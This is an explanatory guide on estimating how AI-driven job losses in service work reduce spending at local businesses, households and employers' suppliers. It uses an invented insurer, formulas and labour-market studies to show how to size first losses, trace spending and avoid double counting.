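# Estimating the Second-Order Demand Effects of AI Automation in Service Economies

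## What second-order demand effects are and what an analyst must estimate

A second-order demand effect is a change in spending on other goods and services that follows from an initial change in jobs or pay. When AI automates paid work, the initial change is the loss of that work. The second-order effects then reach whoever sold goods or services to those workers or their employer. Regional economists have estimated such effects for decades, mostly for stadiums, factories and universities, and many of their tools also apply to AI automation.

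If an insurer hands part of its claims work to AI, five hundred claims handlers might stop coming to its office beside a city's main station. The station café would then sell fewer breakfasts. The canteen caterer would cook fewer meals, and the insurer would want a smaller catering contract at renewal. The landlord would lease the insurer three floors instead of five. The city would collect less tax from several of these businesses.

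This insurer and its figures are invented, but the first link of the chain has real counterparts. In July 2026 the head of Allianz Partners, the travel-insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, said it would cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe. The company cited AI as a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). Business Recorder put the workforce at 22,600, of whom roughly 14,000 handle inquiries and claims by phone. If all the cuts fall on the phone staff, they will eliminate 11 to 13 percent of those jobs. The later links are harder to see because the cuts are spread so thinly that they may not show up in any one café's takings. Eurofound, an EU agency that records such restructurings, lists a little over 120 of them in Germany and the rest in several other countries.

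Displacement here means that AI does work employers once paid people to do, whether through layoffs, unfilled vacancies, shorter hours or lower pay. Exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, not how many jobs have been lost or how much AI is used. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current usage, according to Brookings, the US research institution. An announced layoff is better evidence of displacement than an exposure score, but the stated cause may be wrong. Brookings warns that executives who face constant questions about their AI plans have an incentive to attribute cuts to AI when they are really correcting for over-hiring after the pandemic.

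### Three routes from one lost job

The handlers' pay is the obvious route. People with less income buy less wherever they live, and economists call what they buy because they have pay income-driven spending. The losers are supermarkets, garages, hairdressers and restaurants near home, scattered over the whole area from which the office draws its staff. The size of the loss depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of one more (or one less) dollar of income that shows up as a change in spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical model of firms deciding how much work to automate, has a compact version. The demand lost per automated task works out at

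ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η the share of the lost wage that other income replaces, and λ the share of income that workers spend in the sector under study. Suppose a handler earned €40,000, benefits and new work replace half of it, and 60 cents of each euro would have gone on spending. Each handler then spends €12,000 a year less, and all 500 spend €6 million less.

Workplace spending is a separate matter. It is what people buy because they travel to work, such as fares, lunches and coffee. At €10 a day for 200 days a year, the 500 handlers brought the station district €1 million a year. This spending can disappear even while everyone keeps full pay, as it did when offices sent people home in 2020. That episode is the best source for estimating the elasticity of local spending, meaning how strongly sales respond to the number of commuters.

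The employer also needs less floor space, fewer canteen meals, and fewer train tickets and hotel rooms. These losses come in steps, as contracts and leases end, and they fall on firms that may never deal with a claims handler in person. For example, the *Q1 Trading Update* (2026) from Compass Group, the world's largest caterer, put white-collar workplaces at 20 percent of its business and described the other 80 percent as largely insulated from AI risk. London South East quoted Compass's chief executive as saying that entry-level posts, which he considered the most vulnerable, make up at most 10 to 15 percent of a 13 percent exposure to office jobs. That is 2 percent of the business or less. This is management's own estimate, offered to worried investors, and it assumes that experienced staff are safe, though claims handlers may not be.

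Which routes open depends on the form that displacement takes:

| What happens | Worker's pay | Trips to the workplace | Employer's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Falls, less benefits and severance | Stop | Fall as contracts end |
| Early retirement | Falls to the pension | Stop | Fall as contracts end |
| Vacancy left unfilled | No current worker loses pay; a would-be recruit may earn less | Fewer than planned | Lower than planned |
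| Shorter hours | Falls | May fall | Change little |
| Lower pay, same hours | Falls | No change | No change |
| Remote work, no displacement | No change | Fall | May fall |

The routes overlap, so it is easy to count money twice. The handlers paid for their lunches out of their wages, so if λ covers all their spending, the €6 million already includes some of the €1 million. An analyst has to subtract workplace purchases from one figure before adding the two.

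Analysts also classify the same losses by their distance from the insurer. The direct effect is the change in the industry first hit, the indirect effect is the change in its suppliers (the caterer, the cleaning firm), and the induced effect is the change in businesses where affected workers spend their pay. To trace these effects, analysts use an input-output table, which shows what each industry buys from every other industry. This method can misplace commuters' spending. The regional model that Bess and Ambargis (2011) describe for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* places household purchases where employees live, so it would count a commuter's lunch beside the station as spending in the suburbs.

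The effect also depends on where the insurer's customers are. Insurance is a traded service, sold to buyers elsewhere, so its payroll brings outside money into the city. Local services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, which people buy where they are produced, depend partly on that money. The local job multiplier is the number of additional local-service jobs gained or lost for each traded-sector job gained or lost. Many sources, including Bess and Ambargis, also count the original traded-sector job, so their 1.8 is equivalent to 0.8 here.

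### Gross loss, net loss and the baseline

The café's lost breakfast sales are a gross effect because they count the loss along only one chain of effects. The net effect also counts the spending that rises elsewhere. Bess and Ambargis say that if an amusement park's new rollercoaster draws visitors from another park in the region, the estimate should include only the net change in ticket sales. The same distinction applies within a single company. Compass feeds office workers whose jobs AI may take, but it also serves data centres. Its third-quarter figures, carried by Euronext in July 2026, showed organic revenue up 7.1 percent.

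An analyst must measure both effects against a baseline of what would have happened without the AI adoption under study. If the insurer would have cut 200 of the 500 posts anyway, only 300 of the cuts are due to AI. Comparing with last year isn't enough either, because employment can grow and still fall short of the baseline. The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026) describes five scenarios for the city's jobs and taxes. In the "Job Replacement" scenario, the city gains about 167,000 private-sector jobs between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030 but ends up roughly 96,000 below the baseline, and total tax revenue through fiscal 2030 is about $5.5 billion lower than the baseline. In the worst scenario, which the Comptroller gives a 5 percent chance, the jobs gap reaches 259,000 and the tax gap about $14 billion.

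The Comptroller measures those gaps against a baseline that already assumes gradual AI adoption, with some jobs replaced and others improved. The 96,000 is therefore the difference in jobs between a faster, rougher adoption and a smooth one, not the total number of jobs New York would lose to AI. The forecast effects have not yet appeared in new Manhattan office leasing, which rose 32.3 percent in 2025 to nearly 31 million square feet.

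### Why the answer changes with the map

Leakage is money that leaves the area or the spending stream through taxes, saving or purchases from elsewhere, and it limits how far a loss spreads. If the café buys its coffee and milk from outside the city, part of the revenue from each lost breakfast sale would have left the city anyway. Bess and Ambargis note that small places import more, so their multipliers tend to be smaller.

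AI also creates a new way for money to leave a local economy. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model a region whose service firms can keep specialist teams or buy automated capability by usage. Wages go largely to people who live and shop in the region, while usage fees go to an outside supplier. Profits also leave if the firms' owners live elsewhere, but the fees leave even when the owners are local. Each firm's payroll helps fund the other firms' sales, and for some technologies the model has two stable outcomes. In one, every firm keeps its team. In the other, every firm automates because sales are weak, and sales are weak because the other firms have automated. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how strong the link between payroll and sales is in any real city.

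For a feedback loop, an analyst must estimate the gain, which is the size of each round relative to the one before. For example, a café cuts a shift, the barista spends less, and another shop cuts a shift as a result. With a gain of 0.3, a first loss of €1 million leads to a total loss of €1 million/(1 − 0.3), or about €1.43 million. If the gain is 1 or more, the loop does not die out.

The effect of the 500 handlers' lost spending depends on the area measured. In the station district, a few dozen businesses together lose €1 million a year in sales and recover almost none of it, because few of the handlers live there. The city's loss in euros may well be larger, since it includes the drop in income-driven spending by every handler who lives in the city. But that loss is small relative to the whole city's turnover, and some of the lunch spending moves to shops near the handlers' homes.

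The country can still gain, because the insurer settles the same claims as before. Suppose it pays €4 million a year to a foreign AI supplier instead of €20 million in wages. National value added falls by the €4 million that goes abroad. The other €16 million goes to shareholders, policyholders or the tax office instead of the handlers. Once 100 of the 500 handlers have found work at their old pay, they produce at least €4 million of something else, and each further handler who finds work is a net gain. This result depends on somebody in the country spending the €16 million, which the "Ghost GDP" scenario of 2026 disputes.

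The most important thing to estimate is how quickly people who lose their jobs find new work. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public projects, tells analysts to assume that people leaving other jobs will fill every job a project creates, so that national employment does not change. (The manual calls this "displacement", a different use of the word.) Applied to layoffs, the same assumption would mean that they never reduce national employment. The assumption is reasonable for comparing two road projects, but it is weak support for a forecast about a technology that may reach many offices in the same few years. Brookings cites older research on US states in which employment stayed on a permanently lower path after a local shock. It also observes that clerical jobs are not especially concentrated in particular places, which should help the people who lose them.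 The *Green Book* also tells analysts to show local results alongside national ones, a rule that is easier to accept.

### Four losses that do not add up to one

Reports on a closure or a wave of layoffs often list lost sales, lost output, lost jobs and fallen property values. Adding these figures together can count the same loss more than once. Bess and Ambargis give the example of a university near Austin, Texas, that takes in an extra $10 million in tuition. Using multipliers, they estimate that this generates $21.9 million of gross output, $13 million of value added, $7.6 million of earnings and 240 jobs. The dollar figures add up to $42.5 million, but this total is meaningless because the earnings are part of the value added, which is part of the output.

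Lost spending is the money customers no longer spend. Gross output counts the bread in a café lunch twice, once in the price of the lunch and once as the baker's sale, so it overstates what the economy has lost. Value added excludes purchased inputs, so it is the figure to compare with GDP. A job count doesn't measure hours. The Bureau's model counts a job of 4 hours a week the same as one of 40, which matters a good deal for cafés.

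Property value is a stock, while the others are flows per year. If the landlord's rent falls by €1 million a year and investors pay 20 times the annual rent for such buildings, the building loses €20 million in value. That €20 million is the present value of the rent lost this year and in all later years, so adding it to the lost rent would count the same loss twice. Share prices also reflect expectations for many years, so the fall of as much as 8 percent in Compass shares amid worries about AI can't be compared directly with the 2 percent of business that its chief executive called vulnerable. Analysts were also worried about weight-loss drugs. Lost tax does not belong in the sum either. The *Green Book* treats tax as a transfer, a cost to one party and an equal benefit to another, so it cancels in the national total, although the loss still matters very much to the treasury.

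### The order of work

An estimate goes most safely in this order, because each step uses the result of the one before.

1. Size the first loss against a stated baseline: jobs, pay and days at the workplace, each as its own number.
2. Trace the spending of households and of the employer along the three routes, removing the overlap and whatever leaks out of the study area. Bess and Ambargis caution that a multiplier with induced effects assumes household spending falls by the whole of the lost earnings, which overstates the loss when laid-off workers draw unemployment benefits.
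3. Check the result against measured cases, such as places that lost traded-sector jobs or commuters. If the chain implies three lost local jobs per traded job and the measured cases cluster below one, the chain is probably wrong.
4. Count the offsets: new jobs for the displaced, lower prices, higher profits and the spending out of them, and new tenants for the empty floors.
5. Put a range on the result. The *Green Book* asks for a central estimate with the lowest and highest values that the effect might reasonably take.
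6. Test it by changing one assumption at a time and looking for the switching value, the point at which the conclusion flips. For the invented insurer and the national economy, that point is 100 handlers back in work at their old pay.

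## Sizing the first loss of jobs, pay and days at the workplace

To estimate second-order effects, an analyst needs to know how many jobs will be lost, how much annual pay will go with them and how many fewer days people will spend at the workplace. They also need the locations of the workplaces and the workers' homes, and the timing of the losses. Claims about AI and work rarely come in this form. For example, a consultant might report that AI could do 60 percent of claims handling, or an insurer might announce 500 job cuts. The later steps mostly multiply these figures, so any error carries through to the results.

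### From an exposure score to a number of posts

An exposure score rates tasks rather than employers' decisions. Economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris built one from the French employment service's catalogue of occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a language model judged how well AI could do each task, allowing for the expertise, physical presence and human contact it requires. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that about 4.5 million French employees hold the most exposed jobs. The economists estimate that, since late 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations have fallen by about 75,000 a year. That is under 2 percent of 4.5 million, and it measures a fall in hiring rather than the number of jobs lost.

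To get from a score to a job count, an analyst has to add adoption, cost, demand for the output and redeployment.

Adoption rates depend heavily on which firms a survey covers. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees, in which two-thirds used generative AI in early 2026. Only 31 percent of those users had already seen productivity gains. In the United States, 24 percent of employers were using AI in any business function by October 2026, according to census figures collected in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). Unlike the French survey, the US survey includes very small firms, so the two rates are not a fair comparison of the countries. An analyst who uses the wrong rate can produce an estimate that is off by a factor of nearly three.

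Cost decides which tasks an adopter automates. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a task takes a person one hour at wage w. AI needs k/γ units of computing at price p for the same task (k is the task's difficulty for AI, γ the efficiency of the AI), plus v hours of human review and correction. The employer automates when

pk/γ + wv ≤ w

Suppose a claims handler paid €25 an hour takes an hour to write a letter. If AI drafts it for €3 of computing and the handler checks it in 15 minutes, the letter costs €9.25 and the insurer automates the drafting. If the check takes 55 minutes, the letter costs €25.92 and the insurer leaves the work with the handler. Even in the first case, automation saves only 45 minutes of paid work.

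Lower costs can also increase the amount of work. If AI cuts the hours per claim by 30 percent, the insurer would need 43 percent more claims to keep everyone busy, which is unlikely when claims depend on accidents. Other businesses have more room to grow. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that employment and sales rose in French firms after they adopted AI, and that employment also grew in occupations that earlier research had rated as replaceable. The effect varied by use, with employment growing when firms used AI for IT security and shrinking when they used it for administrative processes. Adopters may have taken some of those sales from competitors, so their growth does not measure the effect on the whole country. The firms that Genre and Parpais describe also do not expect to cut their selling prices much, which limits how many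 extra customers they could gain from cheaper production.

Finally, the employer may move people to other work. For an invented insurer with 2,000 claims handlers, the steps might run like this:

| Step | Assumption | Posts no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could do 60 percent of the work | 1,200 |
| Adoption and cost | The insurer automates two-thirds of that work | 800 |
| Review | Checking takes back a quarter of the time | 600 |
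| Demand | The number of claims rises 5 percent | 530 |
| Redeployment | 30 handlers move to other jobs in the company | 500 |

Mistaking the exposure score for a job-loss figure would have given an estimate of 1,200 lost jobs. The estimate of 500 is still uncertain, because it drops to about 340 if the insurer automates half of the exposed work instead of two-thirds.

### Pay, days, place and date

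The right pay figure is the average for the workers who lose their jobs, not for the whole company. If a company cuts 500 jobs, the lost pay is €20 million a year at €40,000 each, but €15 million if the cuts fall on junior staff who earn €30,000. Companies usually announce savings rather than lost wages, and those savings include the employer's social contributions, which workers would not have received or spent.

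Days at the workplace should be counted separately, because assuming a five-day week will often overstate them. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) highlighted a link in the French research between how well a job suits remote work and how easy it is to automate. The people AI displaces may therefore have been in the office less than their colleagues. If 500 handlers came in 200 days a year, they made 100,000 trips. If they came in only 90 days a year, about two days a week, they made 45,000, and the station district's loss falls from €1 million to €450,000, while the handlers' lost pay stays the same.

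An estimate for one city has to account for both where each job is based and where the worker lives. A company-wide total has to be split by site before it can be used locally. Some of the jobs may be abroad, for instance if the insurer uses a call centre there.

The loss starts when pay and trips to the workplace stop, not when the company announces the cuts. If the insurer announces cuts in January and the handlers leave at the end of August, only a third of the annual loss falls in that calendar year.

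### Four ways to save the same €20 million

The insurer pays its 2,000 handlers €80 million a year in wages. It could cut that by a quarter in several ways, which would have very different effects on the people who sell things to the handlers.

| How the insurer saves €20 million | Current staff who lose pay | Loss for each | Trips lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 500 | €40,000 | 100,000 |
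| Posts left unfilled | None | None | Rises to 100,000 as people leave |
| Hours cut by a quarter | 2,000 | €10,000 | 100,000 if staff drop whole days, none if they work shorter days |
| Pay cut by a quarter, same hours | 2,000 | €10,000 | None |

Posts left unfilled are harder to account for, because they remove future spending without cutting any household's current pay. When a handler retires and the insurer doesn't replace her, her income drops to her pension, but that would have happened anyway and belongs in the baseline. The loss falls on the recruit who would have had the job, and who may not know it. If that recruit earns €28,000 elsewhere instead of €40,000, the loss is €12,000 per post, or €6 million a year for all 500, compared with the €20 million in wages that layoffs would at first take from households. Findings on how families cut back after a layoff don't readily apply to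 someone who never budgeted around the lost salary.

The retired handler no longer buys breakfast at the station café, and nobody takes her place. Once 500 people have left, the café's district has lost the same €1 million as after layoffs, though more slowly. Workplace spending therefore makes up a larger part of the total loss when the employer shrinks by not hiring.

An input-output calculation of household spending has to start from the recruits' €6 million, not the €20 million that disappears from the payroll. The insurer's purchases of meals and floor space still fall with headcount, but late enough that some contracts will have expired by then. Local multipliers measured on sudden plant closures are a rougher guide here than they would be for layoffs. The city's tax revenue may grow more slowly than forecast rather than fall. The payroll saving builds up just as slowly, so an estimate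 that counts all of it in the first year would exaggerate the offsets.

### What the employment data show so far

The distinction matters because most of the evidence points to slower hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the US payroll processor ADP for a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

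The 19 percent gap reflects employers hiring fewer young workers, not 19 percent of young workers losing their jobs. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose about 6 percent, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers have adjusted employment rather than base pay. The sample covers only full-time workers, so it is poorly suited to detecting cuts in hours.

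Even if AI caused the whole gap of 21 percentage points, the loss comes to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. The two most exposed groups held 57 percent of the jobs at ages 22 to 25, and that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Even this estimate may be too high, because a young person who can't get an exposed job and takes a less exposed one widens the gap twice, by making the exposed group smaller and the comparison group larger.

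It is still unclear whether AI caused the gap. Brookings cites research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT. They thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The difference between the most and least exposed fifths also remains about 18 points after adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates.

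Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates' jobs may have weakened for reasons other than AI, or the occupations with more graduates may be the ones whose work AI does well. The authors leave both explanations open and call their findings descriptive, not causal. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

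French data show the same pattern, but contract endings fell along with hires. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combined administrative records on hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with the bank's survey of AI use. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, Le Monde Informatique reported. Contract endings fell 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed.

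An occupation that used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, so it would shrink by 5 jobs a year, not 28. A spending estimate therefore can't count 75,000 missing hires as 75,000 missing salaries. The study found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Fewer departures also slow down an employer that wants to shrink without layoffs. If 200 of the insurer's handlers normally leave each year and that number falls by 23 percent, cutting 500 posts would take more than three years instead of two and a half.

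Results from other countries vary, partly because the studies are designed differently. A Swedish study of the whole workforce up to June 2025 compared occupations within the same employer, which removes the effect of a company doing badly. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell 6.5 percent relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The researchers attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

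Esposito and Zhang cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard that rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in Denmark two years after AI adoption. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found little evidence in November 2026 that AI caused the decline. Head Topics reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that AI does not explain the whole decline.

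None of this amounts to a wave of layoffs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) summarises a 2027 outlook for the United States in which Goldman Sachs economists reach the same view. They expect little hiring or firing through 2027 and larger displacement in the years after. They also warn that the full effect may not appear until a recession, since employment in routine occupations dropped sharply in past recessions and did not recover. If they are right, the loss will not follow a smooth year-by-year path, and an analyst should also model a case in which several years of cuts arrive at once.

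### Why an employer's stated reason is weak evidence

Layoff announcements seem to offer a quick way to estimate the first job losses, because employers give both a number and a cause. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a running US count. Cameron reports that its count through October 2026 included 121,401 announced cuts for which employers cited AI, around 20 percent of all cuts announced that year, and 130,531 for which they cited economic conditions. The AI figure for October was only 1,265, about a tenth of the monthly average, so a projection from any single month could be badly off.

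The number of job cuts is more reliable than the cause companies give for them. Brookings warned that executives have reasons to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) places the first redundancies it attributes to AI mainly in finance and IT, the most exposed industries, but notes that companies sometimes use AI adoption as cover for other motives. A company might also cite AI when it cuts staff to pay for AI equipment, even though no AI has taken over the work.

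The Challenger count can also be too low. It leaves out jobs that employers decided not to advertise, and the studies of young workers suggest that these account for most of the change. Employers worried about their reputation may also describe AI-related cuts as restructuring. The count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on displacement.

The insurer's claims work provides better evidence of whether AI caused the job cuts. AI is a more likely cause if the insurer was already using a system that could handle the claims before it cut the posts, and if it went on settling as many claims with fewer people. If claims fell as fast as staff, the insurer probably lost business and would have cut jobs without AI. Comparing it with similar insurers that have not adopted AI also helps, although adopters may differ in other ways. Any posts that these checks suggest would have gone anyway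 belong in the baseline, whatever reason the press release gave.

### Job losses show up before new jobs

An accurate estimate of displacement can still mislead if it is made early. Esposito and Zhang argue that AI reduces work in existing businesses sooner than it creates work in new ones. An established company already has customers, a queue of support tickets and a standard for a good answer, so it can save labour as soon as the AI works. A founder may write software faster with the same AI, but still has to find customers before hiring anyone.

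From 1982 to 1998, as computing spread, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million a year. This pattern fits the account above, but new firms can only add jobs in such statistics because they start from zero. The paper's more direct test compares industries by their exposure to automation. Existing firms in more exposed industries had clearly fallen behind by 1982. The estimates of later gains at newer firms are too imprecise to show that those gains made up the loss.

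The paper simulates a one-time 50 percent improvement in how efficiently AI uses computing power, together with a fall in the effort needed to start a project. If the improvement arrives at once and existing products take time to win more customers, paid hours fall 4.6 percent and recover in about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which is closer to the observed pace of adoption, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent and recover after almost seven years.

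Payroll statistics often miss new work at first because it begins with founders and contractors. If new work takes one to three years on average to appear in them, the net loss of hours, which actually peaks at 0.23 percent, would appear to peak at 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and hours would appear to recover between 7.7 and 11.7 years after the start. An early estimate would then overstate the net loss roughly three- or fourfold.

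Payroll data appear to miss some activity. The number of US businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, however, and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase. Studies the paper cites find 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI is most helpful for starting one. Payroll data through early 2026 show no clear relation between an industry's exposure to AI and its job gains or losses. The model predicts this result, but we would also see it if AI had no effect on payrolls.

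The three- or fourfold correction is therefore unsuitable for a real estimate. The model follows a single improvement, while actual AI systems keep getting better. It also lets wages adjust until everyone who wants paid hours can find them, so it has no unemployment. Whether hours recover depends on how people respond to higher incomes. When the simulated households choose more free time as they get richer, hours are still about 0.5 percent below the baseline after 15 years.

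The direction of the error does carry over. An estimate made soon after adoption includes more of the displacement than of the new work, so the analyst should label it a gross loss and list new jobs separately, with their own dates. Displacement may still be growing, as the widening gap among young Americans suggests, so an early estimate of the gross loss can be too low even when the net loss estimated from the same data is too high.

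Research by Lin, cited by Esposito and Zhang, found that new kinds of work concentrate in dense places with many skilled workers. So national hours could recover fully while the district around the insurer's office gets none of the new jobs.

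## How households change their spending when pay stops

A claims handler who loses a salary of €40,000 won't spend €40,000 less. Some of the salary went to the tax office and some into savings. Benefits and severance replace part of the rest, a partner may work more, and most people find another job. Over a year, the fall in the household's spending is

ΔC = m(W − T − B − S − P − N)

- W is the lost pay before tax.
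- T is the tax and social contributions no longer due on that pay.
- B is unemployment benefit and S is severance, both after tax.
- P is any extra take-home pay a partner earns.
- N is take-home pay from a new job.
- m is the marginal propensity to consume out of the household's lost income.

Savings do not appear inside the brackets because m already accounts for them. A household that draws on savings or borrows cuts its spending by less, so m is lower. Subtracting savings from the lost income as well would count them twice.

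Suppose tax and contributions take 30 percent of the handler's pay, and benefits replace 60 percent of take-home pay for six months. Severance is €3,000, the partner earns an extra €1,000, m is 0.5, and any new job pays 10 percent less than the old one. The result then depends mostly on whether the handler finds a new job.

| | New job after six months | No new job within the year |
|---|---|---|
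| Lost pay (W) | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Tax and contributions (T) | −€12,000 | −€12,000 |
| Benefits (B) | −€8,400 | −€8,400 |
| Severance (S) | −€3,000 | −€3,000 |
| Partner's extra pay (P) | −€1,000 | −€1,000 |
| New pay (N) | −€12,600 | €0 |
| Lost household income | €3,000 | €15,600 |
| Fall in spending | €1,500 | €7,800 |

The shorter formula from *The AI Layoff Trap* gave a drop of €12,000 for the same salary, partly because that example left out the tax a worker no longer owes after losing the job. Applied to all 500 handlers, that figure would total €6 million. If 400 of them find work after six months and 100 find none, the group spends €1.38 million less in the first year, and the 100 without work account for more than half of that smaller total.

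### What bank accounts show

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, followed the bank accounts of 182,000 US households that received unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. Spending on nondurables, which include groceries, restaurant meals, fuel and clothes but not rent or cars, fell 6 percent at job loss and less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ended, it fell 12 percent in one month, more than in all the previous months combined.

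The households could anticipate that drop in income, since benefits in most of these states last six months. In Florida, where benefits lasted four months, spending dropped after four months, so the drop is hard to attribute to anything else that happens in the sixth month without work. Most spells of unemployment end before the sixth month. The median US spell lasts about three months in normal times, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Consumer spending during unemployment*.

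For the 27,740 households that did use up their benefits, average monthly spending changed very unevenly:

| Category | Before job loss | Shortly before benefits end | Just after benefits end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | $302 | $294 | $247 |
| Restaurants and other food away from home | $193 | $164 | $138 |
| Transport | $156 | $128 | $114 |
| Professional and personal services | $55 | $50 | $45 |
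| Department stores | $19 | $17 | $14 |
| Utilities | $190 | $182 | $173 |
| Insurance | $152 | $159 | $155 |

Restaurants lost sales early, supermarkets lost sales mainly when benefits ran out, and insurers lost almost none. An estimate that cuts spending in every category by the same percentage will assign losses to the wrong businesses and months.

The accounts also indicate how much each term in the formula matters, and benefits matter most. Households that used up their benefits had drawn down an average of only $1,389 of their assets by then, and credit card debt rose by about $20 a month. Ganong and Noel found little increase in other income, so an analyst should set P, the partner's extra pay, close to zero unless local evidence supports a higher figure.

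The value of m is less certain. Ganong and Noel compared states with more and less generous benefits and estimated that an extra dollar of benefits raised nondurable spending by 27 cents. This understates the effect on total spending because it covers only the immediate response and excludes durable goods. Scaling up from food purchases gives about 77 cents. All money leaving the accounts rose by 83 cents, but that includes transfers to savings. If the handler finds no work, an m between 0.27 and 0.77 implies a spending cut of €4,200 to €12,000.

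These households also received unemployment benefits. Only 27 percent of unemployed US households did in 2015, and those that didn't probably cut their spending sooner.

m seems to stay fairly steady across recessions and expansions. Greig, Wheat and colleagues (2021), in *Spending after Job Loss from the Great Recession through COVID-19*, studied more than two million job losses and found similar values in the Great Recession and the expansion that followed, and a value only about 3 cents per dollar lower in the pandemic. An analyst can reasonably use an m from ordinary years to model a wave of layoffs, but not the job-finding rate from those years, because many more people would be looking for work at once.

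Large enough benefits can also keep spending from falling. Spending by recipients rose in 2020, when the US government added as much as $600 a week to unemployment benefits.

### Lower pay for years afterwards

The formula covers one year, but the loss of earnings often lasts much longer. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left distressed firms suffered long-term losses averaging 25 percent of their earnings. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) found that a mass layoff cost US men, over their later careers, the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

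Time out of work explains part of this. *The Consequences of Long Term Unemployment* (Abraham and colleagues, 2016) compared Americans who had been unemployed for three quarters with those unemployed for one quarter. The first group later earned 10 percent less, counting people with no earnings. Among people who had earnings, the gap was 1.6 percent.

If the handler takes a job at 10 percent less pay, the household loses €2,800 of take-home pay in each later year. Savings can't cover a permanent loss indefinitely, so m should move towards 1. The household might then spend up to €2,800 less in the second year, compared with €1,500 less in the first, when severance covered part of the loss. With a 25 percent pay cut, it would lose €7,000 a year.

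Nobody knows yet whether AI displacement will cost workers more or less than those earlier layoffs did. If every insurer automates claims, a claims handler's experience will be worth little to another insurer. But the Pennsylvania workers had spent years with one employer in a declining industrial region, and a 25-year-old handler has much less seniority to lose.

### Fares, lunches and work clothes

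Some spending would stop even if the handler's income did not change. Retirement can help show which, because retirees no longer commute but often have savings or a pension to live on. In *Deconstructing Lifecycle Expenditure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2008) used US survey data on 53,412 households and found that almost the whole decline in nondurable spending after middle age came from food, transport, and clothing and personal care. Spending on the other half of the budget, including housing, utilities and entertainment, did not fall.

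A shortage of money doesn't explain this pattern well, since people short of money would normally give up entertainment before food. Aguiar and Hurst argue that people who work less need fewer journeys and work clothes and have more time to cook. Cooking is an example of what economists call home production, in which people use their own time to replace something they used to buy. Hurst reviewed the research on retirement and found that food spending falls while the amount people eat stays the same.

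Unemployed people have more time too, but they are also short of money. The end of benefits helps separate the effects of time and money, because it cuts income without changing how much free time people have. Before benefits ended, the households in the table had cut spending on restaurants by 15 percent and transport by 18 percent, but groceries by only 3 percent, as one would expect if people stopped commuting and ate at home. When benefits ended, they cut spending on groceries and restaurants by 16 percent each, apparently because they lacked money.

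Work-related expenses account for only a small part of the fall in a household's spending. Ganong and Noel calculate that the temporary loss of income explains $127 of the $158 monthly fall in nondurable spending at job loss, which leaves at most a fifth for fares, lunches and everything else. The café beside the station loses the same sales whether the handler stops coming because of lower income or because there is no longer a commute.

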